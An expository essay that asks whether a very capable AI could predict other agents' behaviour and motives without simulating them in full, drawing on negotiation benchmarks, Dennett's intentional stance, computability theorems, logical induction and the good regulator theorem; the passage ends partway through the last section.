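# Whether a very capable AI could infer other agents' motives well enough to predict them without simulating them in full

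## What counts as predicting another agent

Predicting another agent means working out what a person, an organisation or a computer program will do before it acts, usually from incomplete evidence about what it wants and knows. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all study this problem, and bargaining is a clear example. Suppose a seller advertises a used car at $10,000 but would accept as little as $8,000. The $8,000 is the seller's reservation price, which the buyer wants to know and the seller has good reason to hide. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) explains that negotiators withhold private information for fear of exploitation, so a bargaining program has to learn about the other side from the offers it receives.

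Someone buying a car may have only a few counter-offers, a few remarks and perhaps a guess about why the seller is selling it. A very capable AI in the buyer's place might infer more about the seller's motives from this evidence than a person would. It is less clear how much can be inferred from it, or whether predicting the seller any better would at some point require something close to a working copy of the seller.

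An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its situation, so the seller and a program that bargains for the seller are both agents. An agent's policy is the rule that specifies what it does, or the probability of each action, in each situation. "Come down $200 whenever the buyer goes up, and walk away below $8,000" is part of a policy. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical value to each state or action. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, a seller's reward is the sale price minus the reservation price, or zero if there is no deal. A belief is anything the agent takes to be true. A seller who believes that a second buyer is coming on Saturday will probably bargain harder, whether or not that buyer exists.

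An agent needs some way to turn its wants into actions, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls a planner. The planner p is a function that takes in a reward function R and outputs a policy π, so p(R) = π. It includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A tired seller and a rested one may want exactly the same thing and still make different offers because their planners differ.

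Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behavior. The phrase dates to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff were investigating whether a chimpanzee had a theory of mind, according to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*.

### Copying, extrapolating and reasoning from goals

Exhaustive simulation means predicting an agent by running a copy of its whole decision process, step by step, on the same inputs. If the seller is a program and the buyer has its code, the buyer can simply offer the copy $8,700 and see how it responds. Nobody has the code for a human seller. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) raises the possibility that a representation of the mechanical structure of someone's brain, though complex, could support very strong predictions. But people predict each other without one. *Machine Theory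 of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody estimates the activity of a stranger's neurons before guessing what the stranger will do next.

The word "simulation" causes some confusion here, because psychologists have a "simulation theory" of how people understand each other. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes this theory, in which a person asks "how would I behave in their shoes, with their beliefs and desires?" and uses their own reasoning to find out. This requires no copy of the other person, and it works to the extent that the two minds are alike.

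Extrapolation from past behaviour is much cheaper than a copy and needs no view about what the agent wants. An early version from game theory is "fictitious play", which Albrecht and Stone (2017) describe in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*: each player assumes that the other will choose moves as often as they have chosen them so far. In bargaining, a program can fit a curve to the offers. Baarslag and colleagues give a standard formula for a negotiator who concedes as time runs out. Put into dollars for the car, with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, it becomes

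asking price = 8,000 + 2,000 × (1 − t^(1/e)),

where e sets how early the seller gives way. With e = 1 the price falls evenly. With e = 0.2 the seller hardly moves until late: halfway to the deadline the price is still $9,937.50. A buyer who draws a straight line through the opening price and the halfway price expects $9,875 at the deadline. The seller will actually be asking $8,000.

A better curve would fix this, but the buyer would have to know which curve to fit. A different seller, with a true floor of $9,875 and a steady pace of concessions, would have asked for the same amounts at the start and at halfway. More frequent offers would help the buyer tell the two sellers apart, if both stick to their formulas.

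The other method that takes little computation is to reason from inferred beliefs and goals. A buyer who learns that the seller is moving abroad on Saturday, and thinks nobody else wants the car, can expect the price to collapse on Friday even though the offers so far show no sign of it. This works in situations with no precedent in the data, where extrapolation does badly. It also adds two sources of error, since the buyer may misjudge what the seller wants or how the seller will try to get it. Programs can use both methods at once. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a competitive negotiating program, distinguishes a model of what the opponent prefers from a model of how the opponent bids during a negotiation.

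### Four targets of prediction

So far "predicting the seller" has meant several different things. The buyer might want to know the seller's exact reply to an offer of $8,700, or just the probability of each possible reply. The buyer might only want to know whether the sale will go through and at roughly what price, or might want to know the seller's motive, meaning what the seller is after. Rabinowitz and colleagues built some of this division into ToMnet, a neural network that predicts the behavior of simple agents in small grid worlds from their observed movements. One output gives the probabilities of the agent's next step, and another predicts which objects the agent will end up consuming.

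A predictor can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to accept $8,700, the buyer can have the probabilities exactly right and still guess the reply correctly only half the time. According to Albrecht and Stone, one of the basic assumptions a modelling method has to make is whether the agent always does the same thing after the same history or chooses partly at random.

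An outcome can be easy to predict even when the motives behind it are hard to infer. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had language models bargain in 160 pairings over five-issue deals such as a job offer, with each side holding its own private table of points. The pairs reached agreement 96.2% of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted a deal would almost always have been right. When asked which issue mattered most to the other side, the models answered correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Their estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, an error that would often determine whether a real negotiation ended in a deal.

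An observer can also predict an agent's actions without knowing its motive. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows a human's policy perfectly, and can therefore predict every action, cannot tell which reward function produced it. For example, a seller who wants money and pursues it competently behaves exactly like one who wants to lose money but always chooses the actions best suited to making it. This ambiguity is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but it may not matter to a buyer who only wants to predict the seller's next offer.

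Knowing what a negotiator wants is not enough to predict the deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, and gave some of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The informed models identified these priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning, which does not conflict with the poor guesses that Li and colleagues found, because these models had been given the list. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The final deals also followed the first price named much more closely than they followed either side's preferences, so a forecaster would have learned more from the opening offer than from perfect knowledge of those preferences. The models were Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and newer ones may bargain differently.

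Zhang and colleagues test AI negotiators under three conditions: the negotiator must infer its rival's situation from prices and messages, is given the correct probabilities for that situation, or is told the situation itself. If it earns much more when given the correct probabilities, its own inference was poor. If it still falls short of the best possible play when told the situation, it is failing to act well on what it knows. Among the 13 negotiators tested, nearly all the leading models closed deals when a deal was possible, but they differed considerably in how accurate their beliefs about the rival were.

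### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the share of correct guesses. It suits exact actions and clear outcomes, but it has to be compared with a baseline, as the 96.2% agreement rate shows.

The usual measure for probabilistic predictions is the squared error, known as the Brier score. If the buyer gives a probability q that the seller will accept, the score is (1 − q)² when the seller accepts and q² when the seller refuses, averaged over many predictions. Lower is better. If the seller accepts 70% of offers of this kind, a buyer who is always certain of acceptance scores 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, while one who always says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they had to guess yes or no, both would say yes and be right 70% of the time, so the share of correct guesses doesn't reflect the difference between them.

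Squared error also does not reward exaggeration. If the true chance of acceptance is p and the buyer reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest when the buyer reports the true chance, q = p. Bargaining programs can use this number, which *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) calls the acceptance probability, to find the best offer for their own side among those the other side will probably accept. Language models do not always supply useful probabilities. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stated confidence averaged 0.537 when the negotiator was right about the partner's top priority and 0.520 when it was wrong.

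Predictions about motives are the hardest to score, because the scorer has to know what the motives actually are. Li and colleagues knew them because they wrote the tables of points themselves. For a human seller, the scorer has only what the seller says and does, which is the same evidence the predictor already had.

### The noise ceiling

An agent whose own behaviour varies puts a limit on every predictor. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given that variation. A common way to get at it is to ask people the same questions twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults, who repeated their own answers to a general survey 79.5% of the time after two weeks. (Their best prompted simulations matched people's answers 72.8% of the time.)

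A predictor can be right about a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so "benchmark", Park and colleagues' term for the repeat rate, is safer than "ceiling". Someone might repeat their own answers to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time. If they have a fixed answer to 60% of the questions and toss a coin on the rest, the best possible predictor gets all of the fixed answers and half of the coin tosses right, which makes 80%. If they instead lean equally strongly on every question, giving the favoured answer with probability 0.887, two separate answers still agree about 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113²), but a predictor who knows which way they lean is right 88.7% of the time. A repeat rate of 80% therefore allows a ceiling anywhere between 80% and about 89%, assuming that the person neither remembers the first answer nor changes their mind in between.

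The gap arises because chance affects a repeat twice, once on each occasion, but a prediction only once. The same reasoning applies to correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people and neural networks judge the authenticity of images, uses the square root of the reliability of people's ratings as the ceiling, so a reliability of 0.64 would allow a correlation of up to 0.8.

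A single run of a perfect simulation can therefore predict someone less accurately than a simple rule. For the person whose preference for one answer is equally strong on every question, running a perfect copy once is like asking the same person again, so it matches the original 80% of the time. A rule that always picks the favoured answer matches 88.7% of the time. Running the copy many times and taking its most common answer is as accurate as the rule. To do better, the copy would also have to reproduce the chance events that affected the original's answers.

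There are also limits to how accurately artificial agents can be predicted, and these vary a lot. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to duplicate items in a personality questionnaire. People gave the same answer about 73% of the time, while the language models Qwen and Gemma did so 54% and 99% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a failure to predict Gemma's answers to such items.

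Whether the buyer, or an AI in the buyer's place, can predict the seller without a copy of the seller depends on three things. The first is whether the evidence determines the motive. It doesn't if a seller with a floor of $8,000 would have made the same offers so far as one with a floor of $9,875. The second is whether the motive determines the action, since two sellers who want the same money may go about getting it differently. The third is whether the buyer can work out the action without going through all of the seller's deliberation.

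## Predicting from beliefs and goals instead of physical detail

A buyer expects the price to fall sharply on Friday because the seller is moving abroad on Saturday. The buyer has made this prediction while ignoring nearly everything that will physically happen to the seller in between. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to explain why predictions like this so often come true. In *True Believers* (1981), he compared three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances.

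From the physical stance, the predictor finds out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when judging what will happen to a pot that stays on the burner too long. From the design stance, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only physics will help.) The intentional stance ignores the design as well, and treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett gives the steps in this order:

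1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, considering where it is and what it is for.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

The predictor doesn't need to examine an agent's internal workings, because it works out what the agent ought to believe and want. For beliefs, Dennett's working rule is to assume that the agent knows every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A car's owner, for example, will know about the dent in the door but probably won't know how many people on the street wear glasses. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. For desires, the predictor starts with those nearly everyone has, such as the desires for food, comfort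 and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will help it get these things. The predictor also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

### The Martian and the phone call

Dennett tests the idea against an objection that he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. The objection involves Martians so good at physics that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians see moving particles where a person sees stockbrokers placing orders, and from the particles they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing the idea of a belief or a desire. On this view, beliefs and desires may be only an aid for observers who can't do the physics.

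In reply, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both are watching when the telephone rings in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen. They hear her confirm that the caller, presumably her husband, will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and ask him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag.

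The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to know the physical state of the two people, the car, the shop and everything that might get in their way, and then calculate an hour of physics. Five miles from the house, the car slows down at an intersection and so avoids hitting another vehicle, whose path the Martian has had to calculate over hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows nothing about the other vehicle and needs only a few steps of reasoning. The driver wants the dinner to go well, he has heard the request for wine, and shops sell wine, so he will stop at one. Dennett writes that the Earthling's prediction would look like magic to a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire.

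The Earthling's prediction is less detailed than the Martian's. It leaves out the route and the brand of wine, and it would miss a brake failure on the way, which the Martian would foresee. Making the prediction takes the Earthling little effort, but it relies on years spent learning English and finding out what bosses and dinner parties are, knowledge that the phone call doesn't supply.

### Why the shortcut could work

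The example supports an argument that can be put in three steps:

- Behaviour contains patterns that stay the same when the physical details change.
- Beliefs and desires describe those patterns compactly.
- So someone who reasons from beliefs and desires can predict behaviour with little computation.

Dennett argues for the patterns with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians can predict the broker's exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a fact about the world, even if it predicts every movement correctly.

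Not everything has patterns of this kind. Dennett admits that one could describe a lectern as an agent that wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could predict that without mentioning beliefs. Thermostats are a harder case, since Dennett is willing to treat them as very simple believers. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, in which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The broker's many ways of placing an order pass easily. A thermostat that always switches the boiler by the same mechanism presumably fails, because describing the mechanism would cover every case.

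A description that used to predict an agent's behaviour may stop working if the agent's circumstances change enough. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the LessWrong forum that applies Dennett's ideas to AI, compares such an agent to a computer in liquid helium.

A later paper, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), makes the meaning of "compactly" clearer. It shows rectangles of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming five black bars, and then adds random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule and listing the exceptions may take fewer. Under Dennett's definition, a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

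The saving depends on the number of errors. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, information theory puts the average length of the list of exceptions at no less than

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

That is about 73 bits when p is 1% and about 730 when p is 25%. At 50% it is the full 900, and the bars have disappeared. An exact description of the picture with 25% errors is therefore hardly worth making. But someone who only wants to predict the next dot can use the rule, ignore the errors, and be right three times out of four.

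Descriptions in terms of belief and desire can be short because they leave out exceptions. How much to leave out depends on how serious the resulting mistakes would be. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the same data. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Jones uses a less accurate rule but makes more bets, and may end up just as rich. Dennett accepts that when a physical prediction conflicts with one based on beliefs and desires, the physical one is more reliable, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical.

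More than one compact description may also fit the same person well. Two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to someone, predict that person's behavior equally well hundreds of times, and still disagree about what the person would do in a life-or-death decision. Dennett thinks that in some cases no further fact would settle which observer had described the person's real beliefs.

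A short description can still take a long time to use, as another of Dennett's examples shows. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. These rules are the complete physics of this world, and they are shorter than almost any account of somebody's goals. Yet mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Predicting its next move from the physics means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ updates. An observer who realises that the arrangement is playing chess can instead look at the position and think of a good move.

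The saving that matters here is in work, so the third step of the argument holds only when getting from the beliefs and desires to the action takes little work. It takes very little in the wine example but a great deal with a strong chess player, because working out what the player ought to do is the whole difficulty of chess. The intentional stance still narrows the possibilities, since Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have anything in their favor.

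### Are people rational enough?

The method starts from what a rational agent would do, but people often make mistakes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, presses this objection with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. A customer who is two cents short and assumes the boy is rational would have to conclude that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is a cheat. In practice, anyone would think he isn't very good at sums yet. Similarly, we might explain a spacecraft's spin by saying that the astronaut saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. This ordinary explanation makes no sense if the astronaut is by definition an ideal reasoner.

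Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, a seriously irrational agent has no coherent set of beliefs to describe, so the predictor has to fall back on the design stance, as people sometimes do with the insane. The lemonade stand seems to be a problem for this reply, since people can predict the boy without knowing how his brain is wired. The soft line starts from ideal rationality and adds what experience teaches about human error. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) moves some way towards the soft line by denying that a rational agent has to believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

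Dennett also argues that we should expect people to be rational because evolution would favour creatures that believe what they ought to. Stich answers that evolution favours useful beliefs, which can be false. For example, an animal that falls ill once after eating a food may live longer if it then avoids every similar food, even though it will be wrong about most of them.

Stich is right about the ideal, but the soft line is enough for prediction. A customer who knows that the boy gets confused when he has to carry a digit can predict which sums he will get wrong. In planner terms, the predictor replaces a perfect planner with a realistic one that includes the agent's usual errors. This takes more work, because the predictor has to learn the errors as well as the wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. It still takes far less work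 than the Martian's physics.

### Theory or simulation

Stich thinks people measure each other against themselves rather than against an ideal, which is why they cope easily with familiar mistakes but can't make sense of someone who reasons in a way they can't imagine. His view bears on a long dispute about how people predict each other.

According to "theory-theory", people predict each other using a body of mostly unspoken generalisations, for example that someone who wants something and believes an action will get it tends to take that action. They apply these much as they apply their everyday knowledge of physics to a cup near the edge of a table. The rival simulation theory, developed in the 1980s by the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, holds that people imagine being the other person and reuse their own decision-making. Heal argued that no theory could list everything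 that might be relevant to someone's thinking. The natural way to predict a competent person's answer to 17 times 6 is to do the multiplication yourself.

Dennett doubts that predicting people by pretending to be them avoids the need for a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he'll do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much he knows about bridges, and he asks why pretending to be another person should be different. Goldman replies that it is different when the two minds work the same way. People have no internal process that works like a bridge, but they do have a human decision-making process, which will give the right output for the right input even if they don't know how it works.

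Experiments haven't settled the matter. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers and later asked how much they would sell them for. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, against $1.96 for those who had been handed one. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that people who hear about this experiment don't expect the difference, which is odd if they predict by running the same process that produced it. Defenders of simulation replied that hearing about a ticket is a different input from owning one. Anton Kühberger and colleagues later found the effect hard to reproduce.

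Whether people predict each other with a theory or by simulation matters a lot for a predictor whose mind is unlike its target's. If people use a theory, then the theory exists, and a sufficiently capable AI could learn it without being anything like a person. If they simulate, the Earthling's success is weaker evidence that a compact theory of human behaviour exists. The phone call may have been enough only because the Earthling already had a brain much like the caller's, in which case an alien mind would first have to build a model of such a brain.

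That would not amount to copying each target, though, because the AI could learn once what people have in common and reuse it for every seller, adding what it knew about each one. Most people probably mix the two methods. A buyer might imagine being in the seller's position and then correct the result, knowing that the seller is much less patient.

### Predicting a more capable agent

Simulating an agent by asking what you would do in its place goes wrong when the agent is more skilled than you. A chess amateur who tries to foresee a game against a strong engine this way will imagine an amateur's moves on both sides, and so a fairly even game, despite knowing that the engine will win. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the engine Stockfish 17 to make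 this point. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play them, and so would be at least as good as Stockfish, but a much weaker player can predict that it will win.

This is possible because many different games have the same result. Suppose that at each of 40 turns the engine has three moves that all win, and the amateur can't tell which it will choose. That makes 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, sequences of engine moves. The amateur has almost no chance of naming the right one, but loses in all of them.

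The engine's goal isn't enough for this prediction, since the amateur is trying to win too. The amateur also has to know how much stronger the engine is. The Elo rating system used in chess turns a rating advantage of d points into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An 800-point rating advantage gives an expected score of 0.99. Between two equally rated engines, the expected score is 0.5, and knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict which one will.

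The Stockfish page extends the point to AIs acting in the real world: the smarter they are, the harder it is to predict their exact actions and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals. This is plausible when an agent has many ways to reach its goal and can find another if one is blocked. When there is only one sensible way, the action is as easy to predict as the outcome. For example, an amateur can predict a strong chess engine's reply when its king is in check and it has only one legal move.

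Chess also makes the prediction look easier than it usually is, because everyone knows Stockfish is trying to win, and a win is always possible against a weak enough opponent. When an AI is selling the car, its goal may be unknown or out of reach. However clever it is, it can't get $12,000 from someone who has only $9,000 to spend. And a buyer who doesn't know whether it is trying to get the highest price or the quickest sale can be sure that it will bargain well but still have little idea what the final price will be.

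## When a program's behaviour can be known without running it

If the car's seller is a program, a buyer who knows its code and all its inputs, including the result of any coin toss, can predict it exactly by running a copy. Whether the buyer could predict it with less computation depends on the program, and two short programs show how much this can vary.

### A million steps, with and without a shortcut

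The first program starts with a whole number from 0 to 15. A million times, it multiplies the number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then 1 again. The values repeat every 16 steps, and a million is 62,500 × 16, so the millionth value is 1.

Another shortcut works even when the cycle is too long to write out. Applying the rule twice turns x into 5(5x + 3) + 3 = 25x + 18, which is the same as 9x + 2 (mod 16). Applying the new rule twice covers four steps and gives x + 4. After 19 doublings in all, a single rule covers 524,288 steps, and combining it with six of the earlier rules gives a rule for exactly a million. These 25 short calculations replace a million steps and skip most of the values in between.

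Programmers have long used rules like this, with much larger numbers, to generate sequences that look random. An observer can sometimes predict these sequences without seeing the code. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on such sequences. The networks learned to continue sequences whose multiplier and added number were new to them. This worked with a modulus (16 in the example) as large as 2³² if the modulus was the same in training and testing, and up to 2¹⁶ if it was also new. The networks did this partly by treating the digits of each number separately, which helps because the last binary digits follow short cycles. In the sequence above, for example, odd and even numbers alternate.

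The second program uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into an output of fixed length. Changing one character of the input changes the output completely. The program hashes a word, then hashes the result, and repeats this a million times. Nobody knows how to get the last output without computing all the others in order.

Some long hashing computations provably have no large shortcut if the hash function is idealised, meaning that its outputs are random and can only be learned by looking up each input. *Sustained Space Complexity* (2017) describes protocols in which someone proves they have done a long chain of hashing, and a checker can verify the proof without repeating all the work. *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World* (2020) shows that in one such protocol, cheating by skipping a fixed share of the N sequential rounds almost always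 fails, even for a quantum computer that looks up many inputs at once in each round. Real hash functions are not ideal, and nobody has proved that they have no shortcut.

A program with no shortcut can still run quickly. An ordinary computer can compute a million hashes in about a second, so a buyer facing a seller of this kind could run the copy.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. To see why it has no general solution, suppose that somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a contrary program that asks H about itself and does the opposite: it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about this program whatever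 it answers, so H can't exist. (The same trick causes trouble for programs that read each other's code.)

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what a program does. It covers any property of the answers a program gives to its inputs, such as "accepts an offer of $1". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has it. In the case of the $1 offer, for any program P, one can write a seller that runs P to the end and then accepts whatever the buyer offers. This seller accepts $1 exactly when P stops, so a method that worked for every seller would also solve the halting problem.

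Both results depend on programs that may run forever. If the seller has to reply within an hour, the buyer can run the copy for an hour and see what happens. The time hierarchy theorem is more relevant to whether the buyer could have predicted the reply with less work. It shows that computers can solve some problems in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives as an example that, for inputs of length n, computers can solve some problems in about n² × (log n)² steps but not in about n².

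Nobody can therefore build a general-purpose predictor that works out what any program will do in far fewer steps than the program takes. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, a universal machine, which can run any other program from its code, can be sped up by a factor of at most about (log n)². These results concern how the work grows as inputs get longer, so they still allow savings by a constant factor, such as a tenfold speedup.

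### Why a particular mind may still be predictable

A proof that H can't predict every program needs only one program on which H fails. Its author designed the contrary program to defeat H, but most programs have other purposes. None of the three theorems shows that a given seller or person is one of the hard cases, or even that a single reply to a single offer is. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single result is one that just prints it, but the buyer would have to know which program that is.

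Prediction often works in practice even where a general method is impossible. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on the termination tasks of a 2025 software verification competition. The models were often very good at predicting whether a program would stop, but they frequently failed to describe an endless run in a form that a proof checker would accept. A buyer could benefit from the prediction without the proof, as long as the seller's program was ordinary.

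Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, conjectures that for most systems that develop step by step, the only way to know step n is to go through the steps before it. He calls this computational irreducibility. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can be made to play chess, is a system of this general kind.

Computational irreducibility is hard to define exactly. If it means that every method has to pass through the same states as the system, then a method that passes through slightly altered states and corrects the last one would count as a shortcut, although it saves no work. Zwirn and Delahaye propose a definition that allows for such near-copies, and prove that if a system is irreducible in their sense, no computation can reach its nth state faster than simulating it. Wolfram's claim that most systems are irreducible is still a conjecture. *Computational Irreducibility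 and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI can't get around irreducibility, but also that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects that take little effort to predict. So even if he is right, what the buyer needs to know may well be one of these predictable aspects.

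Suppose the selling program sets its minimum price at $8,000 plus the last three decimal digits of the millionth hash. The buyer has to compute a million hashes to know the exact price, but can see from the code that it is between $8,000 and $8,999. An offer of $9,000 will succeed, an offer of $7,900 will fail, and an offer of $8,500 has about an even chance. The buyer could see all of this just as easily if the program computed a trillion hashes.

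A human seller's brain might be irreducible in the same way, with no quick way to work out its exact state on Friday afternoon. If so, no one could beat the Martian at predicting the seller's every movement, but the buyer could still predict that a seller who is moving abroad on Saturday will accept a low offer.

### Probabilities for unfinished computations

Giving the $8,500 offer an even chance is odd, because the code and the inputs already determine whether it will succeed, and the buyer has both. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A perfect reasoner therefore has to be as sure of every provable fact as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so it would know the millionth hash at once.

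*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. It can be pictured as a stock market in which each statement, such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7", has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the algorithm's probability for the statement. A separate, slow process proves theorems one after another, which gradually reveals what the shares are worth.

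The traders in this market are simple programs that look for mistakes in the prices. A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and it is efficient if the work it does on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm finds such prices by combining more and more traders, limiting what each can lose, and setting each day's prices so that the combination gains almost nothing.

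This is enough to make the algorithm learn patterns. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. For each input, the market sells a share that pays $1 if the output is one of those three numbers. If these shares kept selling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one, wait for the program to finish, and gain at least five cents each time, without limit. Since no trader can do this, the prices must approach $1. From some day onwards, the market assigns a probability close to 1 by day n that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if the program needs centuries more to compute it.

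When there is no pattern to find, the prices settle at the right frequency. If the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for digits of π too far out for anyone to compute in time, a trader could keep selling at that price and pay out on only about a tenth of the shares. The price therefore falls to 10 cents, assuming no efficient trader can predict the digits. Similarly, a logical inductor facing a series of sellers that use ever longer chains of hashes would come to assign a probability of about 1/2 to an offer of $8,500 and a probability near 1 to an offer of $9,000.

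The guarantee holds only "from some day onwards", and that day may be extremely far off. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives the time a logical inductor needs to become nearly sure of any given provable statement. Such a formula could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible for the same reason that solving the halting problem is. The guarantees also apply to infinite series of related statements, not to one sale on one Friday, and the buyer can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on this seller. The algorithm's inventors call it "ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal".

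Logical induction is an inefficient algorithm, but if a program is slow enough, it eventually predicts patterns in the program's output with less work than running the program would take. This shows that such prediction is possible in principle, but not that an AI could do it quickly enough to be useful in a negotiation.

### Must a good predictor contain a simulation?

People who still think that a predictor must contain a simulation of its target in some disguised form often cite the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. If a model here means a working copy, an AI that steered negotiations well would have to contain copies of the people it dealt with.

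The theorem itself is much more modest. The system is in some state S, the regulator responds with an action R, and together these determine an outcome Z. For a heating controller, S might be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

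where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the controller chooses at random on cold days between a setting that brings the room to 19°C and one that brings it to 21°C. Always choosing the setting for whichever temperature is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this controller isn't optimal. In any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take must lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state, which makes R a function of S. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system for that reason alone.

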